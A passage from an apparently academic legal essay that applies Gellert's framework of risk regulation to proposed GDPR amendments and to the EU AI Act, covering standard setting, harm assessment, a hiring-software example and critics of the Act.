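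In both articles, scholars discuss the compliance question through Gellert's earlier work and draw on the book mainly for its regulatory framework. Others share the book's doubts about risk management, though Yeung and Bygrave take the lesson of the financial crisis from Black rather than from Gellert.

### Proposals to make the GDPR more risk-based

Since 2025, the EU's institutions have been considering changes to the GDPR, several of which their supporters present as simplification. One of the first would, according to Stockreiter, require detailed records of processing only where the risk is high. This would reduce the record-keeping duty but make monitoring harder, since authorities often begin with the records. It would not change the GDPR's standards, so a firm without records would still have to respect purpose limitation.

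The Commission went further in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it would have changed the definition of personal data so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. This would have narrowed the range of data to which the principles apply, without changing the principles or who sets them. In effect, no standards would have applied to the excluded data.

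Member states opposed the new definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, announced their agreed negotiating position. According to White, the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other identifiers. Negotiations between the institutions can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position. The campaign group noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy.

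The changes were still a proposal on 17 November, when Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reported on a study by the European Trade Union Institute. The study concluded that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data protection rights. The report gives the example of Uber drivers, who used data access requests to defend their rights as workers. Such requests let people check on a controller themselves, so restricting them would again weaken monitoring without changing the standards.

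The most thorough plan for a risk-based GDPR comes from the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers independent of the EU institutions. Its *Simpler, Fairer, More Effective* (2025) proposes three levels of regulation. Large controllers, such as those that process data on more than 100,000 people beyond what contracts or legal duties require, would face extra duties for high-risk processing. Small businesses, charities and individuals would get a "light regime" for other processing, if processing data is not their core business. The current GDPR would cover the cases in between. The Institute would also ban some harmful practices, even with the person's consent, and exempt some processing that it considers nearly harmless.

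Most of these changes would adjust duties, but the light regime would also change who sets the standards. A small hotel would still need a lawful ground for processing its guests' data and would still have to keep the data secure. But the list of provisions that would apply to it omits Article 5, so purpose limitation and data minimisation would no longer bind it directly. National laws on contract, employment, tort and private life would take over, and courts would have to interpret them in line with the Charter. Legally, the power to set standards would pass to member states and their courts, but until a guest sued, the hotel would in practice decide how long to keep copies of passports.

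The European Law Institute would move away from meta-regulation for dangerous processing by replacing the controller's judgement of what is high-risk with a statutory list, which the Commission could amend. The list includes trading in personal data, most profiling and fully automated decisions with significant effects. This returns to what Gellert's 2015 article called the regulation of risk. The college's two assessors would no longer have to argue about whether predicting who will drop out is high-risk, but they would still have to judge how much danger remained after the safeguards.

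The Institute's plan also addresses the doubt Gellert and Tomíšek share about whether organisations can assess their own risks. It would relieve many of the organisations least able to do so of that task, and the Institute argues that authorities would then have more time for serious cases. But a small organisation whose processing is dangerous in a way the list doesn't mention would have no duty under the GDPR to find that out. White's account of the Council's position includes nothing like the three levels. Gellert's full version of meta-regulation would let a controller decide for itself whether purpose limitation is worth having, and none of the proposals would allow this.

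## What the framework shows about the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, six months after Gellert's book came out. That November, Gellert (2021) published *The role of the risk-based approach in the General data protection Regulation*, subtitled "Business as usual?", which compares the role of risk in the GDPR and in the proposed Act.

The EU adopted a rather different law in 2024. During the negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament added a definition of risk, an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant danger, and an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they also added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. In his book, Gellert asks who performs each function of regulation under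 data protection law. The book and his article both predate the final text of the Act, so asking the same question of the Act takes his framework further than he did in either.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, such as scraping photographs from the internet to build facial recognition databases. The next category, high-risk systems, includes parts of products that safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. High-risk systems must meet detailed requirements, which fall mainly on the provider (the company that develops the system) and less on the deployer (the organisation that uses it). Chatbots and some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, and the rest are subject to almost no duties.

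### Who sets, checks and enforces the rules

In Gellert's terms, the legislature kept much of the standard setting for itself. It decided which practices to ban and which uses count as high-risk, and the Commission can add a use to Annex III only if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. This part of the Act works like command and control. For example, a company is not allowed to build a database of scraped faces even if it thinks it could run one safely.

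Even the bans leave something for companies to judge, though. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities covers systems "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm, so somebody has to estimate the likelihood. The newest ban, on "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, also requires some judgment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, bans the sale of any system intended for that purpose. If a system has another purpose, the ban applies only where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

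For high-risk systems, the Act sets requirements in broad terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for turning these into technical standards. Providers don't have to follow the standards, but those that do are presumed to comply with the requirements. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces the proposal's system of conformity checks back to older EU product safety law.

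Gellert's contrast between command-and-control regulation and meta-regulation involves two main parties, the state and the regulated organisation, and standards bodies are neither. Companies send experts to these bodies' committees, so industry helps write the details, but a single provider can't rewrite a standard to suit its own product. The legislature has therefore given up some of its power to set standards without handing it to individual firms.

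The AI Act also depends on the standards bodies' timetable. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The European Union gave this delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. From the day the GDPR applied, by contrast, controllers had to work out for themselves what "necessary" meant.

Unlike controllers under the GDPR, providers also make the first decision about how much risk is acceptable. Article 9 of the Act requires them to reduce the risk that remains after their safeguards to an acceptable level. The GDPR tolerates some remaining risk too, but its principles already limit which data a controller may hold and for what purpose. The Act's requirements mostly concern the quality of a system, meaning its data, records, accuracy and human oversight. They don't set how many good applicants a hiring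 program may wrongly reject, so the provider is the first to decide that number, within the limits of other laws such as those against discrimination.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk requirements if it poses no significant risk of harm, and the provider makes that assessment. This goes beyond the partial delegation Gellert found in the GDPR, under which controllers mostly decide how to comply rather than whether to. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose a method of measurement, or adjust what it measures, so that their systems are classified as lower risk. The provider must still document its assessment and register the system after the 2026 amendments, which cut some of the information it has to register.

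Monitoring also begins with the provider. For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own system before sale, while outside bodies mainly test biometric systems and regulated products. After sale, national authorities can demand documents, order a system off the market and impose fines. The Commission's AI Office does this for certain systems, including many that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. The Act thus combines firmer command and control than the GDPR, through its bans and lists, with fuller meta-regulation of high-risk systems.

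### Harm or compliance

Gellert's account of compliance risk, in which harm to people counts as the consequence of a breach, fits the AI Act less well than the GDPR. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 9 requires providers to look for known and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in predictable ways. Providers must then take measures against those risks, test the system, and repeat the process for as long as the system is in use. They do not have to identify a likely breach before counting a harm.

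Gellert called compliance risk the only notion of risk that could reconcile fixed rules with making organisations manage risk. But the AI Act's fixed requirements on data, documentation and human oversight bind every provider of a high-risk system, whatever the provider's risk assessment finds, and Article 9 also requires providers to look for harm. A legislature can evidently combine fixed rules with a duty to manage the risk of harm. This removes one of Gellert's reasons for reading risk in the GDPR as compliance risk, but it doesn't settle what Article 35 GDPR means, since the GDPR doesn't define risk.

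Assessing harm to a fundamental right still requires legal judgement. A team can count the injuries a faulty machine causes without any legal analysis. Establishing that an employer's ranking program discriminates is harder, because that may depend on whether the employer has a good reason for using a criterion that puts women at a disadvantage. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes fundamental rights as often undetermined and open to different interpretations. Providers will have to choose among these interpretations, and engineers are likely to make some of the choices.

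Providers have little official help with calculating risk. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for it in the Commission's documents, from its original impact assessment to its recent guidelines. They cite work by Gellert from 2021, along with Yeung and Bygrave, for the argument that measuring the value of a fundamental right is inherently contradictory, but they think assessors can quantify risks to rights if they put severity first. Once the technical standards are out, though, many providers will probably just check their compliance with them, whatever Article 9 requires.

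Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess harm. Before using most Annex III systems, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. So must firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. These deployers must describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what specific harms those groups may suffer, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if the harms occur.

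*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) finds a precedent for the assessment in data protection law, which since its early generations has used procedures focused on the risks of each stage of processing. This is close to what Gellert meant by "always". But Article 27 is weaker than the GDPR in one respect. Under the GDPR, a controller that can't reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority and wait for its advice, whereas a deployer under Article 27 only has to notify the relevant authority of the results.

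The 2026 amendments make the disagreement over Article 35 matter in practice. A deployer may now refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, wherever that document already meets an obligation under Article 27. Suppose a public hospital followed Gellert's reading when it assessed an AI system for deciding which patients get emergency care first. Its assessment lists likely breaches of the GDPR and their consequences for patients. If the system uses accurate data lawfully but sends patients with unusual symptoms to the back of the queue, the assessment may omit that harm. In that case the hospital could not properly rely on the copied pages, but a busy official might not notice the omission.

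### The hiring program under the Act

The logistics firm's program for ranking job applicants is a high-risk system. Annex III covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, and the European Commission uses CV-sorting software as an example. The vendor can't rely on the exemption in Article 6(3), which doesn't cover systems that profile people.

Under the GDPR, nearly all the duties fell on the firm, as the controller, and a vendor that merely sold the program had none. The AI Act reverses this, which is typical of what *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls a product safety regulation. The vendor must run the risk management system, train the program on relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check that data for bias. It must also write technical documentation and instructions, build in automatic logs,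 make human oversight possible, and show that the program is accurate, robust and secure against attack. Before selling the program, it must put a quality management system in place, declare that the program conforms to the Act, attach the CE mark and register the program in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor how the program performs and report serious incidents. The GDPR also requires accuracy, records and security, but for personal data, and it does not impose these duties on the maker of a product.

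The firm also has new duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to staff with the competence and authority to do it, keep the logs for at least six months, and warn the vendor of risks it notices. It must also tell applicants that it uses the program, even though recruiters make the final decisions. A rejected applicant can ask what role the program played. The GDPR's comparable rules mostly concern decisions a machine makes alone, so the firm could largely avoid them by having a recruiter review the list properly.

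The Act also settles whether anyone may use sensitive data to check the program for bias, an awkward question under the GDPR. A new Article 4a lets the vendor use data on ethnic origin for this if other data, including synthetic data, won't do. The vendor must restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extended the permission to deployers such as the firm. In Gellert's full version of meta-regulation, the firm would have weighed the value of the check against the danger of holding the data. Under the Act, the legislature has already done most of that weighing, and the firm has to show only that its case meets the Act's conditions.

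The hard case under the GDPR was the combined effect of many employers' lawful rankings on people who change jobs often. The vendor is better placed to see this effect than any one employer, because it sells to all of them and must update its risk assessment with what it learns after the sale. Article 9 requires the vendor to address only risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. This risk seems to qualify, because the vendor could make job changes count for less in the ranking. The vendor could still object that being ranked low is not harm to a fundamental right. An authority could reply that the Charter protects the right to engage in work, but that argument might not succeed.

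The AI Act doesn't require the firm itself to assess the harm, because Article 27 doesn't cover a private logistics company hiring warehouse staff, though it would cover a city council using the same program. The firm's only impact assessment is still the one under Article 35 GDPR, so whether that article concerns compliance or harm matters as much to the firm as before.

### What applies in December 2026

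None of this binds the vendor or the firm yet. The amendments postponed the high-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III, including Articles 9 and 27, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they postponed the requirements from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Most of the Act's other rules began to apply in August 2026. The bans have applied since February 2025, except the one on nudification and child abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

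Some systems will remain exempt after those dates. If the vendor lawfully sells at least one copy of its program before December 2027, it can keep selling that program without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore use an exempt program on job applicants years after the law has taken full effect.

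Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only gave Brussels more time. She also objects that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. A reader can accept her description of the amendments without sharing that complaint. They moved dates and reduced paperwork, and for a program like the vendor's, the same bodies will set the standards as before. The changes are more substantial for some physical products. The Commission can now limit requirements where product safety law protects people equally well, and machinery is now regulated almost entirely under its own legislation.

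### Competing accounts of the Act

The legal scholars Giovanni De Gregorio and Pietro Dunn place three EU laws on a scale from bottom-up to top-down regulation. The GDPR is at the bottom-up end because organisations assess their own risks. The AI Act, which the two scholars studied as a proposal, is at the top-down end because the legislature sorts the risks in advance. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is between them. De Gregorio and Dunn argue that all three laws are meant to strike the best balance between innovation and the protection of rights.

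Gellert's framework supports the second part of this account, since he too treats proportionality as the common element. In Gasiola and colleagues' reading, the AI Act first weighs the harm a system may do to rights against the purpose it serves, and then weighs the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation. Emotion recognition at work, for instance, is generally illegal but is legal for medical or safety purposes, even though the intrusion is the same. These two weighings closely resemble those Gellert found in human rights law and risk management.

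The contrast between a bottom-up GDPR and a top-down AI Act is less secure. It holds for the sorting of systems into classes, but the legislature also sets the data protection principles, and no controller can opt out of them by assessing its risk as low. Under the AI Act, a provider can leave the high-risk class after its own assessment and can judge how much remaining harm is acceptable. On those two points, the AI Act is more bottom-up than the GDPR. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), much like Gellert's 2016 article, treats the rights-based approach as a form of risk regulation whose rules apply whatever the level of risk. By that definition, the bans are the most rights-based part of the AI Act, even though the Act is known for its risk-based approach.

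Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that important provisions of the Act don't follow a risk-based approach at all, although he thinks the EU can correct this when it applies the Act. His examples include the chapter on general-purpose AI models, and the European Parliament's briefing supports him on this point. It describes the Act as regulating these models by their capabilities, whereas it regulates AI systems by the risks they pose. Gellert's framework is consistent with Ebers's finding but gives less support to correcting these provisions, since Gellert didn't regard the GDPR's fixed minimum as a defect in itself. A rule that ignores the level of risk may be a mistake, or it may be meant to protect something the legislature didn't want companies to weigh.

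The digital rights organisation Access Now took nearly the opposite view to Ebers. Before the Commission published its proposal, Access Now called for a law based on rights, arguing that rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests". It added that companies would play down risks to get their products out, and that the GDPR is "not fundamentally a risk-based law". Its analyst Daniel Leufer later argued in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the AI Act is less able to protect human rights because it departs from the GDPR's approach.

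The first of these claims goes too far as a description of the law, because courts do weigh rights against business interests. Gellert's analysis also complicates the contrast with the AI Act, because many of a controller's duties under the GDPR also depend on risk. But he shares the worry about companies judging themselves, and his three functions make the critics' comparison more exact. Under the GDPR, people can monitor controllers themselves by demanding the data held about them, and they can claim compensation. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that under the proposed AI Act the people affected had "no rights, and almost no role". The final Act gave them a right to complain to an authority and, for most Annex III uses, a right to an explanation, but that is still much less than the GDPR gives them.

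However, the two laws apply together. The AI Act leaves the GDPR almost entirely intact, so a job applicant keeps every right she had before. The critics' objection is strongest where the GDPR doesn't apply and the AI system's use isn't on the high-risk list in Annex III. If a bus company uses AI to redraw its routes from anonymous passenger counts, and the new routes cut off a poor district, the program processes no personal data and probably falls outside Annex III. Neither law would then require the company to consider the effect on the people who live there.
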